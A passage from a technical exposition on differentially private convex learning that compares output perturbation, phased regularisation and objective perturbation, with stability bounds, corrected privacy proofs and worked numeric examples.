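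Without privacy, reaching this accuracy often takes a manageable amount of computation. For smooth losses, Bassily and colleagues' 2019 paper uses a solver called SVRG, which combines gradients on single records, which are quick to compute, with occasional gradients on the full dataset. Each round multiplies the bound on the solver's expected error by 0.9. Starting from 1, the bound reaches 0.01 after 44 rounds and $10^{-6}$ after about 130.

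The square root is not just an artefact of the proof. Take the loss $\|b \odot w\|$, which is the previous example with its centre at the origin, and add the regulariser $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$. The exact minimiser is $w = 0$, which is also the best vector for the population. Now suppose that no training record shows coordinate $j$, and consider

$$\tilde w = \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha}{\lambda}}\;e_j.$$

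Every training loss is zero at $\tilde w$, so the regularised objective exceeds its minimum by exactly $\frac\lambda2\|\tilde w\|^2 = \alpha$. A fresh record shows coordinate $j$ with probability $1/2$, so the population loss of $\tilde w$ is

$$F(\tilde w) = \frac12\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha}{\lambda}}.$$

This is half of the upper bound for $L = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the vector $\tilde w$ has length 1 and a population loss of $0.5$, although its regularised objective is only 0.01 above the minimum. Avetisyan and colleagues use a rescaled version of this example to show that an arbitrary approximate minimiser needs an accuracy of order $a^2$.

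The example requires a huge number of features. A given coordinate is invisible in all $n$ records with probability $2^{-n}$, so the chance that at least one of $d$ coordinates is invisible is $1 - (1 - 2^{-n})^d$. For 20 records and about a million features, this is 63%. To reach a similar probability with 10,000 records, $d$ would have to be of order $2^{10{,}000}$. The example rules out a better general dimension-independent bound, but it does not show that approximate minimisers do badly with 100 features.

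Generalised linear models avoid the square root in any dimension, because the gap between their population and empirical losses is small on all of $W$ at once. So in the running example, an empirical error of 0.01 adds only about 0.01 to the bound on the population loss. If the population loss of such a model is also $\lambda$-strongly convex, Avetisyan and colleagues give a faster rate. With probability at least $1 - \rho$, the excess population loss of every vector in $W$ is then at most twice its excess empirical loss plus a term of order $L^2\log(2/\rho)/(\lambda n)$.

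For other losses, the square root is costly under privacy, because noise prevents the learner from making $\alpha$ arbitrarily small. The best private algorithms for strongly convex objectives have an excess empirical loss of order $L^2d\log(1/\delta)/(\lambda\varepsilon^2n^2)$. Setting $\alpha$ to this value gives an extra population loss of

$$L\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha}{\lambda}} = \frac{\sqrt2\,L^2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}}{\lambda\varepsilon n}.$$

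In the example this is $0.0061/\lambda$, about 30 times the stability term $0.0002/\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ reduces this term but increases the bias $\lambda/2$. The total is smallest at $\lambda \approx 0.11$, where it is also about 0.11, compared with an optimal rate of about 0.014.

For general $n$ and $d$, balancing these terms gives a bound of order $LM(d\log(1/\delta))^{1/4}/\sqrt{\varepsilon n}$. In 2014, Bassily and colleagues combined regularisation with private minimisation in this way, and their bound has the same $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ dependence as the one obtained by lowering $\varepsilon$. The 2019 analysis of noisy gradient descent avoids the square root by bounding the stability of the algorithm itself, so the output need not be close to the exact minimiser.

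## Adding noise to the minimiser

The most direct way to make the regularised minimiser private is to compute it as usual and then add random noise to the result. This is called output perturbation. It applies a general recipe that Dwork and others published in 2006, and Chaudhuri and colleagues worked it out for regularised classification in 2011. With Gaussian noise, the algorithm is as follows:

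1. Choose $\lambda$ without looking at the records.
2. Compute $u_S$, the vector in $W$ that minimises $\hat F_S(w) + \frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$.
3. Draw a vector $Z$ whose coordinates are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma = q\Delta$, where

$$\Delta = \frac{2L}{\lambda n}, \qquad q = \frac{\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

4. Output the point of $W$ nearest to $u_S + Z$.

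Here $\Delta$ is the sensitivity of the regularised minimiser, which follows from strong convexity and the Lipschitz condition. The noise per unit of sensitivity is $q$, which is 6.18 in the running example. The Gaussian mechanism makes $u_S + Z$ private, and step 4 preserves this privacy because it is post-processing.

The sensitivity $\Delta$, which is multiplied by $q$ to set the privacy noise, also bounds the generalisation gap when multiplied by $L$. Data-independent noise does not weaken argument stability, so the algorithm is uniformly stable with $\gamma = L\Delta = 2L^2/(\lambda n)$.

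The 2011 version gives pure privacy by drawing the noise vector $b$ from a density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon\|b\|/\Delta}$. Replacing one record shifts the minimiser by at most $\Delta$, which changes the density at any output by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. This noise has an average length of $d\Delta/\varepsilon$, while Gaussian noise has a length of about $q\sqrt d\,\Delta$. With 100 features and $\varepsilon = 1$, the lengths are $100\Delta$ and $62\Delta$. With fewer than about 38 features, the pure version adds less noise and still gives the stronger privacy guarantee.

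### Adding up the costs

On average, the noise moves the output by at most $\sigma\sqrt d$. By the Lipschitz condition, this raises the empirical loss by at most $L\sigma\sqrt d$. Adding the bound on the gap and the bias from the regulariser gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(\hat w) - F(w^*)\big] \le \underbrace{\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}}_{\text{gap}} + \underbrace{\frac{2L^2q\sqrt d}{\lambda n}}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{\lambda M^2}{2}}_{\text{bias}}.$$

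The table shows these terms in the running example.

| $\lambda$ | Gap | Noise | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 0.16 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

The best choice is $\lambda \approx 0.16$, eight times the best value without privacy. A learner that kept the non-private value of 0.02 would have a guarantee of only 0.64. For this reason, Chaudhuri and colleagues let $\lambda$ change with the privacy level. They contrast their analysis with independent work by Rubinstein and others, which compares private and non-private classifiers at the same $\lambda$. The formula for the best $\lambda$ uses only $n$, $d$, $L$, $M$ and the privacy parameters. If the learner instead tunes $\lambda$ by comparing results on the data, the tuning must also be private.

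For general $n$ and $d$, the smallest value of the sum is

$$2LM\sqrt{\frac{1 + q\sqrt d}{n}},$$

which is of order $LM(d\log(1/\delta))^{1/4}/\sqrt{\varepsilon n}$ when the noise term is larger than the gap. Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Improved Population Loss Bounds*, prove a bound of the same order. Their formula for $\sigma$ is valid for every $\varepsilon > 0$, while the one above needs $\varepsilon \le 1$. However, the constants in their theorem are much larger, and in the example it gives a useless 1.7.

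This bound has the same order as those of the two 2014 methods, which is not optimal. Output perturbation would need about 1.3 million records to lower its bound to 0.014, the optimal rate in the example.

### Why the bound falls short

The generalisation gap is not the problem. At the best $\lambda$ it contributes only 0.001, and without it the smallest possible sum would still be 0.157. What hurts is the conflict between noise and bias. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the noise but increases the bias in the same proportion, so their product does not depend on $\lambda$:

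$$\frac{2L^2q\sqrt d}{\lambda n}\cdot\frac{\lambda M^2}{2} = LM\cdot\frac{LMq\sqrt d}{n}.$$

The last factor has the order of the optimal privacy term. Two positive numbers with a fixed product add up to at least twice the square root of that product. In units where $LM = 1$, the loss that output perturbation adds for privacy is therefore about the square root of the optimal privacy term, which is larger because both are below 1.

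Two problems in the example's unit ball show that a better analysis cannot remove this square root for general Lipschitz losses. In the first, the loss is $\|w\|$ for every record. The regularised minimiser is optimal, but the learner still adds noise, which raises the loss by about $0.0124/\lambda$. In the second, the loss is $-\frac\lambda2w_1$ for every record, where $w_1$ is the first coordinate of $w$. The best vector has $w_1 = 1$, but the regularised minimiser has $w_1 = \frac12$, so the excess loss is $\lambda/4$. Whatever the value of $\lambda$, the learner's excess loss is at least about 0.056 on one of these problems. For general $n$ and $d$, the same two problems give a lower bound of order $LM\sqrt{q\sqrt d/n}$, which matches the upper bound.

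### What smoothness changes

The loss $\|w\|$ has a sharp corner at its minimum, so even a small move away from the minimum costs $L$ times the distance. A $\beta$-smooth loss has no such corner. For any noise vector $Z$,

$$F(u_S + Z) \le F(u_S) + \langle\nabla F(u_S), Z\rangle + \frac\beta2\|Z\|^2.$$

The noise has mean zero and is independent of the sample, so the middle term is zero on average. The noise therefore raises the expected loss by at most $\frac\beta2\sigma^2d$ instead of $L\sigma\sqrt d$. Projecting onto $W$ would make the effective noise depend on $u_S$, so the learner has to skip that step for this argument to hold. The loss also has to be smooth outside $W$.

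Since $\sigma$ is proportional to $1/\lambda$, the noise cost now falls like $1/\lambda^2$, and the learner can regularise less. If $\beta$ is of order $L/M$, the best $\lambda$ gives an excess population loss of order

$$LM\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \Big(\frac{\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}\Big)^{2/3}\right).$$

Lowy and Razaviyayn prove this rate. The exponent on the privacy term is $\frac12$ for general Lipschitz losses, $\frac23$ for smooth ones and 1 for the optimal rate. The exponent $\frac23$ was already implicit in the 2011 analysis by Chaudhuri and colleagues. They show that for smooth linear classifiers under pure privacy, an excess population loss of $a$ requires a sample size of order $d\sqrt\beta M^2/(a^{3/2}\varepsilon)$, apart from logarithms and two terms that are often smaller. Solving for $a$ gives the exponent $\frac23$.

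In the example, with constants set to 1, the privacy term in the smooth rate is smaller than the sampling term only up to about five features. For the optimal rate, this holds up to about 540 features.

Logistic regression does much better than the smooth rate implies, because its loss on a record depends on the noise only through $\langle Z, x\rangle$, which is normal with standard deviation at most $\sigma$ in any dimension. The second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to this inner product is at most $\frac14$, so the noise raises the expected loss by at most $\sigma^2/8$. The table shows how the guarantee for the running example improves as the analysis uses more of the loss's structure.

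| What the analysis uses | Best $\lambda$ | Gap | Noise | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz condition only | 0.16 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.16 |
| Smoothness with $\beta = \frac14$ | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.036 |
| Smoothness and the generalised linear form | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.0004 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

The last row is almost the same as the bound of 0.02 for the regularised minimiser without privacy. This is consistent with the lower bound that grows with $\sqrt d$, because that bound applies to learners whose output lies in $W$. At $\lambda = 0.021$ the noise vector has length about 0.6, so the output may well lie outside the unit ball.

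### Strongly convex losses

If every loss is itself $\lambda$-strongly convex, the learner needs no regulariser and the bias disappears. The gap and the noise remain, and together they are of order

$$\frac{L^2}{\lambda}\left(\frac1n + \frac{\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}\right).$$

In the example's units with $\lambda = 1$, the two terms add up to 0.013. The optimal rate for such losses is much lower, about 0.0001, because its privacy term is the square of the one here.

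Smoothness largely closes this gap. Replacing $L\sigma\sqrt d$ with $\frac\beta2\sigma^2d$ squares the privacy term, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{L^2}{\lambda}\left(\frac1n + \frac\beta\lambda\cdot\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2n^2}\right)$$

up to constants. Lowy and Razaviyayn prove both bounds, as well as versions for pure privacy. Apart from the factor $\beta/\lambda$, the second bound is optimal. If $\beta = \lambda = 1$, as for a loss that curves equally in every direction, it is about 0.0003 in the example with constants included. But $\beta/\lambda$ can be large for a loss that curves steeply in some directions and is nearly flat in others.

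### Regularising in phases

For losses that are neither smooth nor strongly convex, a single round of output perturbation cannot reach the optimal rate, but Feldman and colleagues showed in 2020 that several rounds can. Their method, Phased-ERM, starts each new round from the previous round's noisy vector. Suppose this vector lies at a distance $r$ from a good one. If it is the final output, its loss may be higher than the good vector's by $Lr$. But if the next round uses it as the centre of its regulariser, $\frac\lambda2\|w - \text{centre}\|^2$, then the penalty at the good vector is only $\frac\lambda2r^2$, which is much less than $Lr$ for small $r$, even if $\lambda$ is fairly large.

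The method starts at $w_0 = 0$ and runs about $\log_2 n$ phases, 13 in the example. Phase $i$ does the following:

1. Take $n_i = n/2^i$ records that no earlier phase has used.
2. Compute $u_i$, the vector in $W$ that minimises the average loss on these records plus $\frac{\lambda_i}{2}\|w - w_{i-1}\|^2$, where $\lambda_i = 8^{i-1}\lambda_1$.
3. Set $w_i = u_i + Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $q\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_i = 2L/(\lambda_in_i)$.

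The learner outputs the last $w_i$, projected onto $W$. From one phase to the next, the number of records halves and the regularisation becomes eight times stronger. The sensitivity $\Delta_i$ therefore shrinks by a factor of four, and so does the length of the noise.

Each record enters only one phase. Replacing a record changes that phase's minimiser by at most $\Delta_i$, and the noise hides the change. Later phases use only the noisy vector and other records, so they count as post-processing. The whole procedure is therefore $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private, and the learner need not divide $\varepsilon$ among the phases.

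### The geometric sum

The accuracy proof compares each minimiser with the previous one. Let $u_0 = w^*$. Then

$$F(w_k) - F(w^*) = \sum_{i=1}^k\big[F(u_i) - F(u_{i-1})\big] + \big[F(w_k) - F(u_k)\big],$$

where $k$ is the number of phases. The last bracket is the only place where noise costs $L$ times its length. By then the noise is negligible, with a length of about $10^{-8}$ in the example.

Inside each phase, the proof uses the bound for regularised minimisers, with $u_{i-1}$ in place of $w^*$ and the regulariser centred at $w_{i-1}$:

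$$\mathbb{E}[F(u_i) - F(u_{i-1})] \le \frac{\lambda_i}2\,\mathbb{E}\|w_{i-1} - u_{i-1}\|^2 + L\Delta_i.$$

The term $L\Delta_i$ is the uniform stability of the phase's minimiser, which bounds its generalisation gap. This step is valid only because the phase uses fresh records, so $w_{i-1}$ and $u_{i-1}$, which depend on earlier records, are independent of the new ones.

In the first phase, the distance $\|w_0 - w^*\|$ is at most $M$. In every later phase, $w_{i-1} - u_{i-1}$ is the noise from the previous phase, whose mean squared length is $q^2d\,\Delta_{i-1}^2$. This mean falls by a factor of 16 per phase while $\lambda_i$ grows by a factor of 8, so the penalty halves each time. The table shows the first four phases in the running example, with $\lambda_1 = 0.104$.

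| Phase | Records | $\lambda_i$ | Distance from $w_{i-1}$ to $u_{i-1}$ | Penalty | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.104 | 1 | 0.052 | 0.0038 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.024 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 6.7 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 625 | 53 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

The late phases have few records and very strong regularisation, so they learn almost nothing new about the population. Each one replaces the previous phase's noise with noise a quarter as large in norm, and adds half as much to the population loss bound as the phase before.

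Since $1 + \frac12 + \frac14 + \cdots = 2$, all the penalties after the first add up to at most twice the penalty of phase 2. The stability terms add up to at most $\frac43L\Delta_1$. Writing everything in terms of $\lambda_1$ and leaving out the negligible last bracket, the total is at most

$$\frac{\lambda_1M^2}{2} + \frac{128\,L^2q^2d}{\lambda_1n^2} + \frac{16\,L^2}{3\lambda_1n}.$$

As in the single round, the product of the first two terms does not depend on $\lambda_1$. But it is now $64\,(LMq\sqrt d/n)^2$, proportional to the square of the optimal privacy term, so its square root has the right order. With the best $\lambda_1$, the excess population loss is at most

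$$LM\left(\frac{3.3}{\sqrt n} + \frac{16\sqrt{2d\log(2/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}\right).$$

This is the optimal rate up to constants. The proof uses only the average squared length of the noise. Feldman and colleagues point out that requiring every noise vector to be short with high probability would have added a logarithmic factor.

The large constant 16 cancels most of the phased method's advantage in small samples. In the running example, minimising the three terms exactly gives a bound of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for a single round. With a million records, the bounds are 0.0034 for the phased method and 0.016 for a single round. To reach 0.014, the phased method needs about 103,000 records, while a single round needs 1.3 million. For logistic regression with 10,000 records, a single round is still better, with a bound of 0.020, so the phases are mainly useful for losses without that structure.

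This argument uses stability to bound the gap between empirical and population loss separately in each phase, and it compares each phase with the next in terms of population loss. Unlike the 2019 analysis of noisy gradient descent, it never bounds the excess empirical loss on the full sample.

### Running time

Both methods assume an exact minimiser, but numerical solvers only approximate it. If the solver stops at an objective value within $\alpha$ of the minimum, Lowy and Razaviyayn scale the noise to the larger sensitivity $\Delta + 2\sqrt{2\alpha/\lambda}$. For a single round in the example, keeping the extra noise below 10% requires $\alpha$ to be at most about $3\times10^{-10}$. For smooth losses, fast solvers such as SVRG can reach this accuracy.

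Without smoothness, solving a problem to high accuracy takes many gradient computations, so the phased method solves each problem only as accurately as necessary. If phase $i$ solves its problem to within $L\Delta_i/n_i$, strong convexity puts the approximate minimiser within $\Delta_i$ of the exact one. The sensitivity then rises from $\Delta_i$ to at most $3\Delta_i$, which changes only the constants. Stochastic gradient descent reaches this accuracy in on the order of $n_i^2$ gradient computations, times a logarithmic factor that keeps the probability of failure small. That probability counts towards $\delta$.

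The squares $n_i^2$ add up to about $n^2/3$, so the total number of gradient computations is of order $n^2$. The 2019 algorithm by Bassily and others for non-smooth losses needed about $n^{4.5}$. For 10,000 records, that is on the order of $10^8$ computations compared with $10^{18}$.

For smooth losses, Feldman and colleagues replace the minimisation in each phase with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent over the phase's records. Short steps replace the regulariser by limiting how far one record can move the result, and the learner again adds noise at the end of each phase. The method computes one gradient per record, or $n$ in total. It works as long as $\beta$ is at most of order $\sqrt n\,L/M$. In the running example this limit is about 100, far above the logistic loss's $\beta$ of $\frac14$.

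Repeating the phased method also gives the optimal rate for strongly convex losses, even without smoothness. A run that starts at a distance $D$ from the best vector has an excess loss of order $LDs$, where $s$ is the optimal rate divided by $LM$. If the output has excess loss $a$, strong convexity implies that it is within $\sqrt{2a/\lambda}$ of the best vector, so the next run, on fresh records, can use this smaller distance in place of $D$. Over repeated runs, the excess loss $a$ falls until it is of order $Ls\sqrt{a/\lambda}$, which means it is of order $L^2s^2/\lambda$. About $\log\log n$ runs are enough, or roughly four for 10,000 records. Feldman and colleagues avoid losing a logarithmic factor by giving each run twice as many records as the one before.

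## Putting the noise into the objective

Objective perturbation adds the noise before the minimisation instead of after it. The learner tilts the regularised objective by a random linear term and releases the minimiser of the tilted function:

1. Choose $\lambda$ without looking at the records.
2. Draw a vector $Z$ whose coordinates are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.
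3. Output $\hat w$, the exact minimiser over $W$ of

$$\hat F_S(w) + \langle Z, w\rangle + \frac\lambda2\|w\|^2.$$

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni introduced the method for logistic regression in 2008, and Kifer, Smith and Thakurta analysed the version with Gaussian noise in 2012. The natural unit for the noise is now $\Delta = 2L/n$, the most that replacing one record can change the gradient of the empirical loss. Bassily and colleagues (2019) use $\sigma = L\sqrt{10\log(1/\delta)}/(\varepsilon n)$. In the running example, this is $6.8\Delta$, or 0.00136, and the noise vector is about 0.014 long.

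Output perturbation did badly when every record had the loss $\|w\|$, because any noise moved the learner away from the best vector, $w = 0$. With the noise in the objective, $0$ remains the exact minimiser as long as $\|Z\| \le 1$, since $\|w\|$ rises at least as fast as the linear term can fall, so the noise adds no loss. For the linear loss $-\langle w, z\rangle$, the two methods are equivalent when $W$ is the whole space, because the tilted minimiser is $(\bar z - Z)/\lambda$, which is the ordinary regularised minimiser plus Gaussian noise.

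### The population bound

For any fixed value of $Z$, we can treat the linear term as part of the regulariser. It is the same for both neighbouring samples, so it cancels in the stability proof just as $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ did. Therefore, whatever the value of $Z$, replacing one record moves $\hat w$ by at most $2L/(\lambda n)$, and the expected gap is at most $2L^2/(\lambda n)$.

For the fit, compare the tilted objective at $\hat w$ with its value at $w^*$, the best vector for the population. Since $\hat w$ is the minimiser,

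$$\hat F_S(\hat w) \le \hat F_S(w^*) + \frac\lambda2\|w^*\|^2 + \langle Z, w^*\rangle - \Big(\langle Z, \hat w\rangle + \frac\lambda2\|\hat w\|^2\Big).$$

The bracket is at least $-\|Z\|^2/(2\lambda)$, its smallest value over all vectors. The term $\langle Z, w^*\rangle$ averages to zero, because $w^*$ does not depend on the noise. Averaging over the sample and the noise and adding the gap gives

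$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(\hat w) - F(w^*)\big] \le \underbrace{\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}}_{\text{gap}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2d}{2\lambda}}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{\lambda M^2}{2}}_{\text{bias}}.$$

With the best $\lambda$, the right-hand side is

$$M\sqrt{\frac{4L^2}{n} + \sigma^2d} = LM\sqrt{\frac4n + \frac{10\,d\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2n^2}},$$

which is the optimal rate up to constants. The table compares it with a single round of output perturbation in the running example, using only the Lipschitz condition to bound the loss.

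| Where the noise goes | Best $\lambda$ | Gap | Noise | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the minimiser | 0.16 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.16 |
| In the objective | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.024 |

Adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma/\lambda$ to the output can increase the loss by $L\sigma\sqrt d/\lambda$, which is proportional to the length of the noise vector. When the noise is in the objective, the increase is proportional to the square of a small length. The minimiser moves only to a point where the linear noise term falls by more than the rest of the objective rises, so a steep loss keeps it in place. With this method, lowering the bound to 0.014 takes about 24,000 records, compared with 1.3 million for a single round of output perturbation.

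### The constant in the 2019 theorem

Bassily and colleagues instead make the linear term part of each record's loss, so that for fixed noise the tilted loss is $(L + \|Z\|)$-Lipschitz, and then apply the textbook stability bound. The linear term still cancels from the gap, because it adds the same amount to the population loss and the empirical loss, but the noise now increases the Lipschitz constant. They allow for a factor of up to 4 from this increase when averaging over $Z$, and the textbook bound has another avoidable factor of 2, so their gap term is eight times the one above.

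They combine this with an empirical bound by Kifer, Smith and Thakurta. In their notation, where the regulariser is $\lambda\|w\|^2$, the proof arrives at

$$\frac8\lambda\left(\frac{2L^2d\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2n^2} + \frac{L^2}{n}\right) + \lambda M^2.$$

At the best $\lambda$, each of the two parts equals $2LM\sqrt{2/n + 4d\log(1/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2n^2)}$. Their sum is therefore $4LM$ times the square root, or 0.066 in the running example. The theorem has $2LM$ instead, which would give 0.033. This error does not affect the rate. Keeping the noise out of the Lipschitz constant gives a smaller bound than either of these.

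### What the privacy proof needs

Adding noise to the objective gives a better rate but makes the privacy proof harder, because the distribution of the output then depends on the curvature of the loss. Noise added to the output hides any change in the minimiser up to a known length, whatever the loss.

Suppose that the losses are twice differentiable and that the learner minimises over all of $\mathbb{R}^d$. Write $G_S$ for the regularised objective without the noise. At the tilted minimiser the gradient is zero, so $Z = -\nabla G_S(\hat w)$, and every output comes from exactly one noise vector. Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, use this one-to-one map, which goes back to Chaudhuri and colleagues, to calculate the privacy loss at each output. If $\varphi$ is the density of $Z$, then the density of the output at $w$ is

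$$p_S(w) = \varphi\big(-\nabla G_S(w)\big)\,\det\nabla^2G_S(w).$$

Privacy requires this density to be similar for neighbouring samples, so the proof has to bound a ratio of determinants and a ratio of noise densities.

The two Hessians (matrices of second derivatives) differ only in one record's contribution. In a generalised linear model, this contribution is a number times $xx^\top$, so it has rank one. If the loss is also $\beta$-smooth, the ratio of the determinants is at most $1 + \beta/(n\lambda)$. In the running example, this uses only 0.001 of $\varepsilon = 1$. If the contribution had full rank, the bound would be $(1 + \beta/(n\lambda))^d$, which would use 0.10.

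For this step, Bassily and colleagues assume a rank-one Hessian and $\beta \le \varepsilon n\lambda$ in their notation. At their choice of $\lambda$, the second condition allows $\beta$ up to 331 in the example, far above the logistic loss's $\frac14$. But the hinge loss has no finite $\beta$, so the proof does not cover it.

### The dependence that earlier proofs missed

The noise vectors that produce the same output $w$ on the two samples differ by

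$$g(w) = \frac1n\big(\nabla\ell(w, z) - \nabla\ell(w, z')\big),$$

which has length at most $\Delta$. The logarithm of the ratio of noise densities is $(2\langle Z, g\rangle + \|g\|^2)/(2\sigma^2)$. If $g$ were a fixed vector, $\langle Z, g\rangle$ would be normal with standard deviation at most $\sigma\Delta$, and the calculation would be the same as for the Gaussian mechanism. But $g$ depends on the output, and the output depends on $Z$.

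In their 2012 proof, Kifer, Smith and Thakurta treat the difference $g$ as independent of the noise. Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, point out that this is wrong in general, and Agarwal and others independently found the same error that year. Without more structure, we can't rule out that $g$ points in the direction of $Z$, which could make $\langle Z, g\rangle$ as large as $\Delta\|Z\|$, or about $\sigma\Delta\sqrt d$. The 2019 theorem takes its privacy guarantee from the 2012 paper, so it has the same gap.

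Generalised linear models avoid the problem. The gradient of each loss is a number times the feature vector, and only the number depends on the noise. With feature vectors of length at most 1,

$$|\langle Z, g\rangle| \le \frac Ln\big(|\langle Z, x\rangle| + |\langle Z, x'\rangle|\big),$$

and both inner products on the right are normal with standard deviation at most $\sigma$ in any dimension. Redberg and colleagues use this to repair the proof for neighbours that differ by adding or removing a record. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, treat replacement. With $r = \sigma/\Delta$, their result for the exact minimiser is that the method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private with

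$$\delta \le \frac1r\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;e^{-r^2(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0)^2/2}, \qquad \varepsilon_0 = \frac{1}{2r^2} + \log\Big(1 + \frac{\beta}{n\lambda}\Big),$$

for every $\varepsilon \ge \varepsilon_0$. In the running example $r = 5.8$ is enough, so the 2019 noise level of $6.8\Delta$ was more than sufficient, and the population bound falls from 0.024 to 0.023. No analysis could allow $r$ below 5.10, the exact value for the Gaussian mechanism, because with a linear loss objective perturbation is a Gaussian mechanism.

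For other smooth losses, the corrected bound of Redberg and colleagues grows with the dimension. The privacy term in the excess empirical loss rises from order $\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}/(\varepsilon n)$ to order $d\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}/(\varepsilon n)$, which is no better than the optimal rate for pure privacy.

The 2011 version of the method by Chaudhuri and colleagues does not need $g$ to be independent of the noise. It draws $Z$ from a density proportional to $e^{-c\|Z\|}$. Shifting $Z$ by a vector of length at most $\Delta$ changes this density by a factor of at most $e^{c\Delta}$, no matter how the shift depends on $Z$. Only the determinants remain to be bounded, and the method satisfies pure differential privacy. The table gives population bounds for losses that are 1-Lipschitz on the whole space and have $\beta = \frac14$; the other values are the same as in the running example.

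| Loss | Noise | Privacy | Population bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear | Gaussian, $\sigma = 5.8\Delta$ | $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ | 0.023 |
| Any smooth convex loss | Gaussian, $\sigma = 17\Delta$ | $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ | 0.040 |
| Any smooth convex loss | Density $\propto e^{-c\|Z\|}$ | pure | 0.030 |

The stability bound and the empirical bound hold for every convex Lipschitz loss, since neither uses the privacy proof. However, privacy with dimension-free noise no longer has a proof for losses that have rank-one Hessians but are not generalised linear. Bassily and colleagues remark that Feldman's lower bounds for uniform convergence still apply under the rank-one assumption, so on such losses stability gave a guarantee that uniform convergence could not. In generalised linear models, the gap of any algorithm with outputs in $W$ is at most $2LM/\sqrt n$ even without a stability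 argument, so Watkins and Arora derive their population bound from uniform convergence. Their bound has large constants, and in the example it guarantees only about 0.46 on 99% of samples.

The correction concerns a proof and does not show that the method leaks more in high dimensions. Suppose one record has the loss $L\|w\|$ and all the others have zero loss. Removing that record's influence leaves the direction of $\hat w$ unchanged and changes $\lambda\|\hat w\|$ from $\|Z\| - L/n$ to $\|Z\|$. The standard deviation of $\|Z\|$ stays near $\sigma/\sqrt2$ as the dimension grows, so extra dimensions do not make the change easier to detect. The determinants and the noise densities each contribute a term of order $\sqrt d\,L/(\sigma n)$ to the privacy loss. These terms have opposite signs and nearly cancel, but a proof that bounds them separately does not account for the cancellation.

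### Approximate minimisers and a second noise

The equation $Z = -\nabla G_S(\hat w)$ holds only at the exact minimiser, which a numerical solver does not reach. Iyengar and others proposed a remedy in 2019 called approximate minima perturbation:

1. Run any solver on the tilted objective until the gradient has length at most $\tau$. By strong convexity, the resulting vector $\tilde w$ is within $\tau/\lambda$ of the exact minimiser $\hat w$.
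2. Add a second, small Gaussian noise vector to $\tilde w$ and release the sum.

We can prove privacy by supposing that the learner releases both the exact minimiser $\hat w$ and a noisy version of $\tilde w - \hat w$. Objective perturbation protects the first. Given $\hat w$, the difference has sensitivity at most $2\tau/\lambda$, so the Gaussian mechanism protects the second. The actual output is the sum of the two, so it is private by post-processing. The original proof repeated the 2012 error, and Redberg and colleagues corrected it for generalised linear models.

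Bassily and colleagues use the same idea, limiting the solver's error in the objective to $\alpha$. They split $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ equally between the two steps. By their privacy theorem, halving $\varepsilon$ at least quadruples the variance needed in the objective, but the printed algorithm only doubles it. With $\alpha = \lambda M^2/n^2$, the solver SVRG needs on the order of $n\log n$ gradient computations, and the excess population loss keeps its optimal order.

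A smaller $\alpha$ is better once constants are taken into account. In the running example, the current $\alpha$ makes the second noise vector about 0.036 long, and its effect could exceed everything else in the bound. Dividing $\alpha$ by 10,000 shortens the vector to 0.0004 and raises the number of SVRG rounds from about 210 to about 300, each of which takes slightly more than one pass over the data.

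SVRG guarantees a small error only on average, but the privacy proof needs a bound that always holds. Stopping only when the gradient is short enough ensures such a bound. Redberg and colleagues show that a similar solver still finishes within order $n\log n$ computations with high probability.

The solver and its settings do not affect the privacy guarantee, so the learner can tune them freely. Methods that add noise to each gradient step must use part of their privacy budget on tuning. Redberg and colleagues measured the effect with logistic regression on Adult, a standard classification dataset. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, approximate minima perturbation classified 81.4% of the test records correctly, compared with 78.3% for noisy gradient descent with private tuning. Noisy gradient descent reached 81.6% when they did not count the privacy loss from tuning. At $\varepsilon = 8$, approximate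 minima perturbation reached 84.0% and noisy gradient descent with private tuning reached 83.7%.

Watkins and Arora omit the second noise. They run ordinary gradient descent on the tilted objective from $w = 0$ and release the vector after $N$ steps. They prove that the map from $Z$ to this vector is still one-to-one on the relevant region if $N$ is at least $2(\beta + \lambda)/\lambda$ times a logarithm, or about 23 times a logarithm in the example. The proof covers generalised linear models whose second derivative does not change too abruptly, including logistic regression. The extra privacy loss from stopping early shrinks geometrically as $N$ grows.

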